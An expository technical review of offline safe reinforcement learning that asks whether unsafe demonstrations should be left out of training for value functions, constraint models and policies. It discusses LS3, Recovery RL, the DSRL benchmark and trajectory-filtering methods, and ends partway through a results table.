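# Whether unsafe demonstrations should be excluded when learning value functions from offline data

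## Offline data, constraints and the value functions learned from them

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without the agent acting in the world as it learns. This suits robots, cars and medical treatment, where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. But recordings of real behaviour tend to include failures, and some of these break the safety rules that the trained agent must follow.

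Suppose a robot must cross a room to a goal without touching an obstacle in the middle. Its designers have 50 recordings in which it reaches the goal and 50 in which it hits the obstacle, the same mix that Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) collected for a simulated navigation task in *LS3*. The designers can use these to train a policy, which picks actions, and models that estimate how well the robot will do, how likely it is to collide and what state comes next. It is not obvious which of these models should be trained on the collision recordings. They are poor examples of how to reach the goal, but they are the only direct evidence in the dataset of where the obstacle is.

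Each recording is a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs in one episode. A demonstration is a trajectory that someone recorded to teach the learner.

### The constrained decision process

Researchers usually pose such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a distribution over starting states. The cost is a number separate from the reward, zero on harmless steps and positive on steps that violate a safety constraint. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ and $C(\tau)$ for its total cost, and let $\bar R_\pi$ and $\bar C_\pi$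 be the averages of these totals over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. The aim is then

$$\max_\pi \bar R_\pi \quad\text{such that}\quad \bar C_\pi \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the budget, the largest total cost an episode may incur. A trajectory is unsafe if its own total cost exceeds $\kappa$. In the offline setting the learner has only trajectories from a behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, the rule or mixture of rules that chose the recorded actions, and it often has no description of that policy beyond the recordings.

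A value function estimates what will follow from a given state. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cover both kinds that matter here with one formula:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t h_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad h\in\{r,c\}.$$

With $h=r$ this is the task value, the expected future reward, and with $h=c$ it is the cost value, the expected future cost. The function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ fixes the first action as well as the state. The discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later rewards and costs less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision of cost 1 that is 100 steps away adds only about 0.37 to the cost value, but it adds 1 to $C(\tau)$. A discounted cost value is therefore on a different scale from an undiscounted budget.

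The constraint above limits the average cost per episode. With a budget of 10, a policy passes if it incurs a cost of 18 in half of its episodes and none in the other half. A hard constraint allows no violations and corresponds to $\kappa=0$, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore rules out any episode with a positive cost. Wilcox and colleagues instead limit the probability that any violation occurs, which treats a brief contact and a long one alike. The choice of constraint affects which recordings count as unsafe. Under a hard constraint, a single contact makes a trajectory unsafe. With a budget of 40, a trajectory with 30 violations of cost 1 is safe, so filtering, which removes unsafe trajectories from the dataset before training, would keep it.

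A recording's safety is also separate from how well the robot does the task. A robot that takes the shortest clear route to the goal is safe and close to optimal. One that swings far out before turning in is safe but suboptimal, like the 50 successful recordings of Wilcox and colleagues, which go 20 steps north, 40 steps east and then straight to the goal. A robot that cuts across the obstacle's corner and arrives early is unsafe but earns a high reward, and one that rams the obstacle and stays there is unsafe and earns a low reward. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) sort recordings by whether their total cost is within the budget and then, among the safe ones, by reward. A filter on cost alone keeps the slow detours and removes the fast routes that cut the corner.

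### Two ways to fit a value

The most direct way to learn a task value is regression on recorded returns, or Monte Carlo fitting. For each state in a trajectory, the program adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed, and it trains a network to output that sum. A different route, temporal-difference learning, uses one recorded step and then relies on the network's own estimate for the rest: it moves $V(s)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. This is bootstrapping, and Q-learning is its best-known form. Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

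$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

so it scores the next state by the best action available there, whatever the recorded agent went on to do.

A small example shows how regression on returns differs from Q-learning. Two recordings pass through the same spot $x$ just in front of the obstacle. One starts at $p$, turns aside at $x$ and reaches the goal. The other starts at $q$, drives straight on at $x$ and crashes, which ends the episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and there is no discount. Regression on returns gives $p$ a value of 1, $q$ a value of 0 and $x$ a value of ½, the average of what happened after $x$, which correctly describes the behaviour policy. Q-learning assigns 1 to turning aside at $x$ and 0 to driving on, then passes the larger value back to both starting points. It therefore gives $q$ a value of 1, although no recording leads from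 $q$ to the goal.

Q-learning can learn the values of a better policy than the behaviour policy because its target takes the maximum over next actions. Bootstrapping alone is not enough, since a temporal-difference method that uses the recorded next action still learns the values of the behaviour policy. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved that Q-learning restricted to recorded actions matches or beats the behaviour policy from every state in the data, provided that the environment is deterministic and the state space is finite.

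If the designers delete the crash, the regression estimate at $x$ rises from ½ to 1. Q-learning's estimate at $x$ doesn't change, but the dataset loses the state $q$ and, with it, the evidence that driving on is worth 0.

### Actions the data do not show

That missing evidence is a serious problem for Q-learning because the maximum runs over all actions, including those nobody tried. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole field as answering counterfactual queries about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An action that the data rarely or never show in a given state is out-of-distribution, and the network's value for it is an extrapolation. Fujimoto and colleagues studied the simplest setting, with a table of values in place of a network. They showed that Q-learning on a fixed dataset solves a substitute decision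 process that uses the transition frequencies counted in the data. In that process, every untried action yields a reward equal to its arbitrary starting value in the table.

A network's value estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum over actions favors those that are too high. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. Bootstrapping then carries the inflated estimate back to earlier states, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An agent learning online would try the overrated action, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that this self-correction is absent offline.

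Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well a standard algorithm for continuous actions learns from data collected by another agent, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned at the same time from the same stream of data, which only one of them collected, and the other did far worse in every trial. Even with a million steps of data from a trained expert, the learner failed to learn the task. It soon took actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the greatest possible magnitude, while the actions with the highest learned value were almost always at the edge of the allowed range.

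The usual answer is pessimism, which means assigning low value to actions that the data do not support, or staying away from them. Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model of the recorded actions and let the policy choose only among actions like those. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) proposes a looser rule: the policy must stay within the range of recorded actions but may choose a rare one as often as it likes. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves the choice of action free and changes the values. In a form that *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) analyses, the training loss gains a term

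$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the actions that the learner would now choose. Training shrinks this gap, so unrecorded actions lose any lead they had over recorded ones. Under mild conditions the learned values then lie below the policy's true value.

For a cost value, pessimism means assuming a high value rather than a low one, because underestimating the cost is the dangerous error. Liu and colleagues note that offline methods produce policies that are too risky when they underestimate costs and too cautious when they overestimate them.

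Once the 50 collisions are in the dataset, driving at the obstacle is a recorded action, so a pessimistic rule that only keeps the policy close to the data no longer discourages it. The rewards and costs have to discourage it instead. If the collisions are deleted, the rule discourages the action again, but the learner has fewer supported actions and has to extrapolate in more states.

### Behaviour cloning

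Some methods avoid these difficulties by learning no value function. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action in each recorded state, adjusting the policy to raise $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the dataset. In its plain form it uses neither rewards nor costs, so a policy cloned from all 100 recordings will imitate the crashes as well as the arrivals. The designers can influence the policy only by choosing the data, so filtering is far more natural here than for a method that can use the cost labels.

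Behavioral cloning also has trouble with unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues restate a known result for a cloned policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the kind of states it trained on. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead it to states unlike those in its training data, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The bound falls to order $H\epsilon$ if a teacher can label the correct action in the states the policy itself reaches, but purely offline training has no such teacher.

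### The DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons between methods in this field use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It has 38 simulated tasks and over 75,000 trajectories. Gong and colleagues use it for testing, as does *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

| Suite | What the agents do | Tasks | Trajectories | Budgets |
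|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | reach goals, press buttons, push objects, circle, run | 21 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletSafetyGym | run or circle as a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | drive in traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

Few of these trajectories are demonstrations in the ordinary sense. Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the budget, recorded the agents during training, and merged the results. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They then thinned out regions where many trajectories had nearly the same total reward and total cost. The mix of safe and unsafe behaviour was therefore deliberately spread out, and is weak evidence of how often a working robot would fail. Every step is labelled with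 a cost as well as a reward. In MetaDrive, the cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

In many tasks, the highest recorded reward rises with cost, so unsafe trajectories include some of those with the highest reward. This pattern is much weaker in the SafetyGymnasium goal, button and push tasks, where a lucky starting position can give the agent a clear path and a high reward with zero cost.

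An algorithm's score has two parts. Normalised reward places its total reward between the lowest and highest recorded for the task. Normalised cost is

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

with $C_\pi$ the policy's cost in evaluation and $\epsilon$ here a small positive number that prevents division by zero when $\kappa = 0$. Below 1, the agent counts as safe. Liu and colleagues average this over three budgets, three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes, and the average can hide a failure: an agent with normalised costs of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5 at the three budgets scores 0.9 and passes, although it overspends one of them by half. All the budgets in their experiments are well above zero, too. Results on DSRL are evidence about keeping average cost down, and they carry over to a robot that must never touch the obstacle only with some caution. The benchmark's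 two clones are BC-All, which learns from every trajectory, and BC-Safe, which learns only from those within the budget.

### Four things that exclusion can mean

For the robot with its 100 recordings, "exclude the unsafe ones" could be any of four proposals.

The designers could learn the task value without the trips that ended in collisions. It would then estimate how well things go on the recorded trips that ended safely, and other parts of the system would have to deal with danger.

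Under a hard constraint, excluding unsafe demonstrations from the data used to learn a cost value function leaves only cost labels of zero, and a network that outputs zero everywhere fits such data perfectly. Demonstrations that end in a collision allow the function to learn that the states before the crash were dangerous. These include infeasible states, which do not yet violate the constraint but from which no policy can avoid a later violation.

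Some systems also learn a dynamics model, which estimates the next state from the current state and action so that the robot can test a plan before acting. If the collisions are left out of the data, the model has no examples of the obstacle stopping the robot, so it may predict that the robot can move straight through it.

Finally, the designers could withhold the collisions from the policy alone, so that it never copies the actions that led to them. This is enough for a behaviour clone, but a policy that maximises a learned value can still choose those actions if the value is wrong.

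Filtering the dataset makes all four exclusions at once, so a gain or loss after filtering does not show which one caused it.

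## Leaving unsafe demonstrations out of the task value but not the constraint model

Robot designers can choose the training data for each model separately instead of filtering the whole dataset. They can then use recordings of collisions to train the models that recognise danger, but not the model that scores progress towards the goal. This approach developed from a system that had no unsafe demonstrations to exclude.

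Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, wanted a surgical robot to tie knots faster than its hand-coded demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrations were "suboptimal but constraint satisfying" and that the user could supply a function that checks whether any state violates the constraints. At each step, SAVED samples many plans, which are sequences of actions, and simulates each one several times with a learned dynamics model. It discards plans that violate the constraints too often, as well as plans that don't end near the "safe set", the states from which an earlier run reached the goal. From the remaining plans, SAVED picks the one with the fewest expected steps to the goal, using a learned task value to estimate the steps beyond the end of the plan.

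SAVED first fits that value to the number of steps each demonstration still needed. Once the robot begins to practise, SAVED switches to temporal-difference updates on everything the robot has experienced, including its failures. In a simulated task with a large obstacle, it learned without any violations, even from demonstrations that took five times as long as the final controller. On the real robot, the trained controller tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking about 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations. Safe demonstrations were enough to start the task value, but SAVED never had to learn what counts as a violation because the user's function already specified it.

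### How LS3 divides the data

Such a function is hard to supply when the robot sees only camera images. LS3, from the same group at Berkeley, compresses each image into 32 numbers and plans over predictions of those numbers, which may be too imprecise for a direct collision check. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train a classifier to recognise violations, which requires examples of them. To collect these in the navigation task, a controller started the agent at a random place, moved it in a random direction for 15 steps and then steered it straight at the obstacle.

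| Model | Offline data that train it | Role in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | all recordings | compresses each image |
| Dynamics model | all recordings | predicts the next compressed state |
| Safe-set classifier | all recordings; states from successful demonstrations count as safe | accepts or rejects the last state of a plan |
| Goal classifier | all recordings; final states of successful demonstrations count as the goal | rewards a plan for reaching the goal early |
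| Constraint classifier | all recordings; violating states count as unsafe | rejects plans likely to pass through a violation |
| Task value | in simulation, successful demonstrations only | scores the last state of a plan |

The planner combines these models by searching for the next $L$ actions that solve

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+L-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} f_{\mathcal G}(z_{t+i}) + V(z_{t+L})\Big],$$

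where $z$ is a compressed state, $f_{\mathcal G}$ is the output of the goal classifier and $V$ is the task value. The look-ahead $L$ is only 3 or 5 steps. In simulation, each round of the search samples 1,000 action sequences and runs each of them 20 times through the dynamics model. A plan qualifies if its estimated chance of violating the constraint is at most 20% at every state before the last, and if its last state is likely enough to lie in the safe set. The robot takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

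In this formulation, the task value scores only the last state of the plan, which the constraint classifier doesn't check. That state only has to pass the safe-set classifier. This matters because a value function fitted to safe detours has no data from inside the obstacle. In the navigation task, the obstacle sits between the start and the goal, so the network could easily extrapolate a high value to states inside it. The collision recordings still give some protection, because they help train the safe-set classifier to reject unsafe states.

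Wilcox and colleagues first say that offline training fits the task value to the returns of all trajectories in the dataset. But they then add that in all simulated experiments they updated it only on data from the suboptimal demonstrator or data collected online, ignoring random interactions and the offline demonstrations of violations. The second statement presumably describes what they ran in simulation. It doesn't cover the physical robot, and they give no reason for the exclusion.

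| Task | Successful demonstrations | Other recordings | Share ignored by the task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 50 | 50 violating | 50% |
| Reaching with a two-link arm | 50 | 50 violating, 100 short random | 75% |
| Pushing three blocks | 500 | 300 random, violating or both | 37.5% |
| Routing a cable (physical robot) | 420 | 150 random | not stated |

The rule sorts recordings by who produced them, not by whether they were safe. It leaves out random motion that touches nothing but keeps the agent's collisions during training, which were fairly common. LS3 violated the constraint in about 10% of training episodes on both the reaching and the pushing task.

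### Averaging over demonstrators with different aims

The best argument for the exclusion is that the demonstrator and the crash controller are trying to do different things. Suppose that 100 recordings pass through the same state. In 50 of them the demonstrator heads for the goal and arrives after ten steps, which gives a return of −10 at LS3's reward of −1 per step. In the other 50, the crash controller starts from this state and rams the obstacle. LS3's simulator freezes the agent after a violation until the episode ends, so these recordings collect −1 on each of 100 steps and return −100. Ignoring the discount, regression on returns gives the state a value of

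$$\frac{50\times(-10) + 50\times(-100)}{100} = -55.$$

This is the correct value for a policy that heads for the goal half the time and rams the obstacle the other half, but nobody intends to run that policy. The estimate can also make the planner choose the wrong state. If another state is 40 steps from the goal and no recorded crash passes through it, its value is −40, and the planner will choose it over a state only ten steps away. The estimate also depends on how many crashes the designers happened to record. With 150 crashes instead of 50, it would fall to −77.5, although the task is the same.

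Temporal-difference learning with one value per state again gives −55. Q-learning can instead learn −10 for turning to the goal and −100 for turning to the obstacle, so it values the state at −10. The crashes are then useful evidence that turning to the obstacle is bad. The case for leaving the crashes out is therefore strong for a state value fitted to the whole mixture, but much weaker for a value that takes the action as an input.

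Another option is to keep the data and change the training target. In *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022) train a Q-function on the larger of the temporal-difference target and the return recorded from that point on, so a poor recorded return cannot lower the target. They designed this for suboptimal demonstrations rather than deliberate crashes, and where outcomes depend on luck, taking the maximum will tend to favour the lucky runs.

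This argument does not depend on the demonstrations being unsafe, because a second demonstrator who harmlessly parks the robot in a different corner would distort the value in the same way as the crash controller.

The argument fails when the violations happen by accident under the policy the designers want to evaluate. Suppose the demonstrator aims for the goal in all 100 recordings, but in ten of them the wheels slip and the robot hits the obstacle. Regression then gives 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19, which is correct because a robot that follows the same policy will slip about as often. Deleting the ten crashes would raise the estimate to −10 and hide the risk of crashing.

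Applying the rule therefore requires knowing why each violation happened. Wilcox and colleagues knew this because they wrote both controllers. The data in DSRL come from agents trained under many different budgets, so a collision could result from a loose budget or from bad luck, and the cost label is the same in both cases.

### Evidence on the exclusion

In their ablations of LS3, Wilcox and colleagues removed the safe set, simplified its classifier, and varied the planning horizon and the thresholds for the safe set and the constraint. They report no run in which the task value also learned from the violating recordings, so we don't know whether excluding those recordings helps, or by how much.

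The nearest thing to a test concerns the safe-set classifier, which has a similar problem with mixed data. If a state lies on both a successful demonstration and a crash, it receives conflicting labels. Here Wilcox and colleagues kept all the data and changed the target to

$$\max\big(\mathbb{1}(s_t),\; \gamma_S f_S(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_t)$ is 1 if the state belongs to a successful trajectory and 0 otherwise, $f_S$ is the classifier's output and $\gamma_S$ is a discount. A state on a failed run thus gets partial credit if the next state looks safe. Without this change, LS3 performed about as well in navigation, learned much more slowly on the reaching task and did significantly worse at pushing. The treatment of mixed recordings can evidently matter a lot on harder tasks, but this result doesn't tell us how much it matters for the task value.

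Wilcox and colleagues also offer more direct evidence, though only in a remark. As a baseline, they used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a Q-function (its critic), and they initialised both from the demonstrator's data alone. They also tried training the critic on all the data given to LS3 and "found that this hurt performance". This is some evidence against the idea that a Q-function can be trained on crashes without harm. One possible explanation is that the updates require extrapolating values for the cloned policy's actions in places where the demonstrator never went. But Wilcox and colleagues give no numbers for this comparison, and the additional data included random motion as well as crashes. The baseline was also weak to begin with, since it never completed the navigation task during training.

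Another baseline, the offline reinforcement learning method AWAC, learned from all the offline data. It completed 31% of its training episodes in navigation, where soft actor-critic completed none. It did worse than soft actor-critic on the other two tasks, completing 26% of episodes against 50% at reaching, and under 1% against 43% at pushing. The two algorithms differ in too many ways for these figures to be evidence for or against excluding unsafe demonstrations.

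There is better evidence for training the constraint model on unsafe demonstrations than for leaving them out of the task value. When Wilcox and colleagues removed the constraint condition from the planner on the pushing task, the agent violated the constraint more often.

### Recovery RL

A year before LS3, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) separated the two kinds of data more sharply. Its agent has a task policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy that steers it away from danger. The recovery policy and a safety critic are trained on an offline dataset of violations, which need not contain any successes. The task policy's data buffer starts empty, but in tasks where the goal is hard to find by exploration, the policy is initialised with a separate set of task demonstrations.

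The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If $c_t$ is 1 when the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, its training target is

$$c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

When the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

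LS3's constraint classifier recognises only states that already violate the constraint, and relies on the dynamics model to predict a few steps ahead. The safety critic can assign risk well before a collision, because bootstrapping carries the risk back to earlier states. Deliberate crashes are quite suitable training data for the critic because it takes the action as an input, and its target uses the next action from the agent's current policy rather than the recorded one. It can therefore learn that driving at the obstacle is dangerous without treating every state on the way there as certain to end in a collision. Constrained offline methods use a similar separate critic for cost.

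The task policy learns from the outcomes of the whole system's actions. When the recovery policy intervenes, the task policy's buffer stores the action the task policy proposed, instead of the action actually taken, together with the outcome. The task policy can then learn that proposing to drive at the obstacle only leads the recovery policy to turn the robot away. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Violations that occur during practice also enter this buffer, so here too the task policy learns from those violations but not from the staged demonstrations.

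Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much the offline violations helped on a simulated task in which a robot arm must lift one block without toppling its neighbours. Performance dropped sharply when they skipped the offline training of the safety critic and recovery policy. It dropped far less when they stopped updating these two models during practice. They normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

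In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to escape it. These results are good evidence that violations help an agent learn about danger, but the researchers did not test whether adding the same recordings to the task value's training data would harm it.

### Optimistic forgetting

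Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, state that a method like LS3 needs both demonstrations that reach the goal, to learn how to get there, and demonstrations that intentionally violate the constraints, to learn the bounds of the safe set. They rebuilt LS3 with the same restriction on the task value and did not test the restriction either.

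In one of their experiments, deliberate violations are hard to tell from accidental ones. They trained an agent to learn four distinct skills, instead of writing controllers by hand, and sorted the resulting behaviour. The successful demonstrations came from the one skill that could reach the goal from the normal starting point. The violating demonstrations came from collisions that all four skills, including that one, produced when they started from random places. The training had penalised contact with the obstacle, so these collisions look more like accidents than staged crashes. By the argument above, the goal-reaching skill's collisions should count towards its value, but the rule inherited from LS3 leaves them out.

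Quessy and colleagues also found that LS3 could fail completely when it had too few demonstrations. The agent often missed the goal during practice. These failures lowered the task value and shrank the safe set until the agent hardly left its starting position. On a simple navigation task, LS3 needed 125 demonstrations to avoid this.

Their remedy, optimistic forgetting, checks the agent's last 25 episodes and deletes them from the data buffer if their normalised return is below 0.5. With forgetting, LS3 needed only 25 demonstrations for the same task. They also tested a harder version in which the agent controls its acceleration instead of its velocity. LS3 had failed there with every number of demonstrations they tried, but with forgetting it learned to reach the goal from 125.

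This exclusion differs from LS3's because the deleted episodes come from the agent's own policy, so an accurate value of that policy should include their returns. Quessy and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "effectively introducing an optimism bias", and they justify it by the exploration it allows. The method also deletes episodes based on return rather than safety, so it removes those in which the agent sat still at the start as well as those in which it crashed. Since all the models learn from the same buffer, any collisions in the deleted episodes disappear from the constraint classifier's data too. Quessy and colleagues say that forgetting improves the accuracy of the constraint estimator, but the results they give for it are returns and maps of the safe set, not violation rates.

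If an agent continues to practise, its new failures enter the buffer and can show that its estimates were too optimistic. A robot trained only on a fixed set of recordings gets no such evidence before it is in use.

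## Training only on safe trajectories

The designers could also filter the whole dataset and train an ordinary learner on only the safe trajectories. This is much simpler than constrained optimisation, which must balance reward against safety throughout training, and the policy has no unsafe behaviour to copy. The robot in the room has 50 safe trips to the goal, which may be enough to learn the route.

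This crude method works surprisingly well. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) compared BC-All, which clones every trajectory, with BC-Safe, which clones only those within the cost budget, on fifteen DSRL tasks. BC-All kept its average cost within the budget on two tasks, and BC-Safe did so on twelve. Three established methods that use the cost label of every step succeeded on only five, four and two tasks with their cost limits set to the budget. Training on less data doesn't alone explain the gain, since a clone of equally many randomly chosen trajectories exceeded the budget on fourteen tasks, and a clone of those with the highest reward exceeded it on all fifteen.

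How much reward is lost by filtering varies greatly between tasks. On Ant, where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, filtering cut the cost from 175 to 6 against a budget of 20, and the reward barely moved, from 2876 to 2871. On PointGoal1, where a small robot drives to a goal among hazards, the cost fell from 36.94 to 12.60 against a budget of 25, but the reward fell by about 40%, from 17.46 to 10.44. The Ant recordings evidently include safe runs that earn nearly as much reward as the unsafe ones. In PointGoal1 the goal can lie in the middle of the hazards, where caution reduces the reward more. CarGoal1 didn't need filtering, because BC-All already met the budget of 25 with a cost of 22.44. BC-Safe lowered the cost to 8.98 but earned 35% less reward.

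### Boundary-to-Region

Some of the lost reward is due to the learning method rather than the removal of unsafe trajectories. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same budget filter as BC-Safe but achieves higher reward with the remaining trajectories. The table shows normalised reward and cost, averaged over each part of DSRL.

| Suite | BC-All (reward / cost) | BC-Safe (reward / cost) | Boundary-to-Region (reward / cost) |
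|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.42 / 0.73 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

BC-Safe meets the budget on 31 of the 38 tasks and Boundary-to-Region on 35.

Boundary-to-Region's policy is a transformer, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. At each step it takes as input the recent states and actions, along with two labels giving the reward and cost still to come in the recording. When the robot is in use, the designers set the starting labels to the reward they want and the cost they allow. With a budget of 10, they would set the cost label to 10. But few recordings have a total cost of exactly 10, so the policy has few examples of how to act under that label.

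After deleting the trajectories over budget, Boundary-to-Region therefore shifts the cost labels of the others. If $\hat C_t$ is the cost still to come at step $t$, the new label is

$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

A recording with a total cost of 4 originally has labels that fall from 4 to 0. With a budget of 10, its new labels fall from 10 to 6. The labels of every safe recording now start at 10, which is the label the policy will receive in use, so it can learn from all of them how to act under that label.

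After the shift, the label measures the unspent budget and no longer predicts future cost. A trajectory with no violations starts with the same label as one that uses the whole budget. Under a hard constraint, the shift changes nothing because every remaining trajectory has zero cost.

In tests on nine tasks, removing the shift raised the cost on almost every task without changing the reward. Removing the filter raised the cost markedly and made results less stable, though the reward rose slightly on some tasks. This second result is weaker evidence for excluding unsafe trajectories than it seems. If the rest of the method stayed the same, the shift also applied to the unsafe trajectories, so one with a cost of 30 would have started with the label 10. In that case, the test shows that labelling unsafe behaviour as within budget is harmful, but it provides little evidence about unsafe behaviour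 with correct labels.

### Certified Safety Curation

Both of these methods require the total cost of every trajectory. DSRL supplies it, but it can be hard to obtain for a real robot. Haroon and Fleming's method, Certified Safety Curation, relies on easier judgements about which of two short clips is safer and whether a whole episode went over budget.

The method first trains a network $V$ that assigns a safety value to each state. For each task, Haroon and Fleming drew 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips from the quarter of trajectories with the lowest cost and the quarter with the highest. The network learns to predict which clip in a pair is safer, using the model

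$$P(\sigma^+ \text{ safer than } \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\big[\sum_t V(s^+_t) - \sum_t V(s^-_t)\big]\big)}.$$

The method receives only the order within each pair, not the costs. The comparisons came from DSRL's cost function, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judgements, although Haroon and Fleming did test it with simulated labelling errors.

The method then scores each trajectory by averaging $V$ over its states. The values of single states are noisy because training constrains only their sums over clips, but averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of the noise.

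To decide how far down the ranking to go, the method draws 200 trajectories at random and labels each by whether it went over budget. It tests keeping the top 15% of the dataset by score, then the top 20%, and so on up to the top 70%. For each cut, it calculates the probability that the labelled sample would contain so few unsafe trajectories if just over 25% of the selected trajectories were unsafe. If this probability is at most 10%, the cut passes and the method tries the next one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut that passed.

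About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall into the top 15%. For this cut to pass, at most four of them can be unsafe, so the sample has to look roughly twice as clean as the target. With $\alpha = 0.25$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $S$ for the selected trajectories, the procedure guarantees that

$$\Pr\big[\text{the method certifies } S \text{ and more than a fraction } \alpha \text{ of } S \text{ is unsafe}\big] \le \delta,$$

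where the probability is over the random draw of the 200 trajectories. The proof needs no assumption about how good the scores are. Bad scores only make certificates rarer.

A 10% bound on this joint event doesn't make each certificate 90% reliable. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each trained scorer. On PointGoal1, 65% of draws produced a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal2, only about 5% of draws produced one, and all of those certificates were wrong. The guarantee held on both tasks, but a certificate is very weak evidence on a task where draws rarely produce one.

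If even the top 15% fails the test, the method does not certify any selection. It instead keeps a selection based on a cautious estimate of how many trajectories are safe, and labels it uncertified. This is the only correct outcome on Hopper, the one-legged robot, because only 11% of its trajectories are safe. Even with a perfect ranking, about 27% of the trajectories in the top 15% would be unsafe.

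Finally, the method trains a policy to imitate the selected trajectories. If the selection is certified, the designers can first discard the half with the lower reward. Haroon and Fleming advise against doing this with uncertified selections, where the trajectories with the highest reward are often the unsafe ones. On Hopper, discarding the lower-reward half of an uncertified selection raised the average cost to 82, against a budget of 20.

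The guarantee covers only the training set, not the policy learned from it. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the cloned policy's cost was 59 against a budget of 20. BC-Safe trains only on safe trajectories but still exceeded the budget on three tasks, because some of those trajectories have costs close to the budget and the policy copies them imperfectly.

### Results on fifteen tasks

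The budget is 20 for the first five tasks, which limit speed, and 25 for the others, which involve steering a robot.

| Task | BC-All (reward / cost) | BC-Safe (reward / cost) | Certified Safety Curation (reward / cost) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2596 / 106 | 2170 / 3 | 2124 / 3 | yes |
| Walker2d | 2698 / 10 | 2700 / 5 | 2661 / 1 | yes |
| Ant | 2876 / 175 | 2871 / 6 | 2499 / 1 | no |
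| Hopper | 993 / 131 | 365 / 18 | 998 / 3 | no |
| Swimmer | 120 / 92 | 119 / 37 | 116 / 59 | no |
| CarGoal1 | 15.59 / 22.44 | 10.12 / 8.98 | 8.45 / 7.85 | yes |
| CarGoal2 | 6.00 / 38.49 | 3.71 / 16.40 | 3.65 / 19.35 | no |
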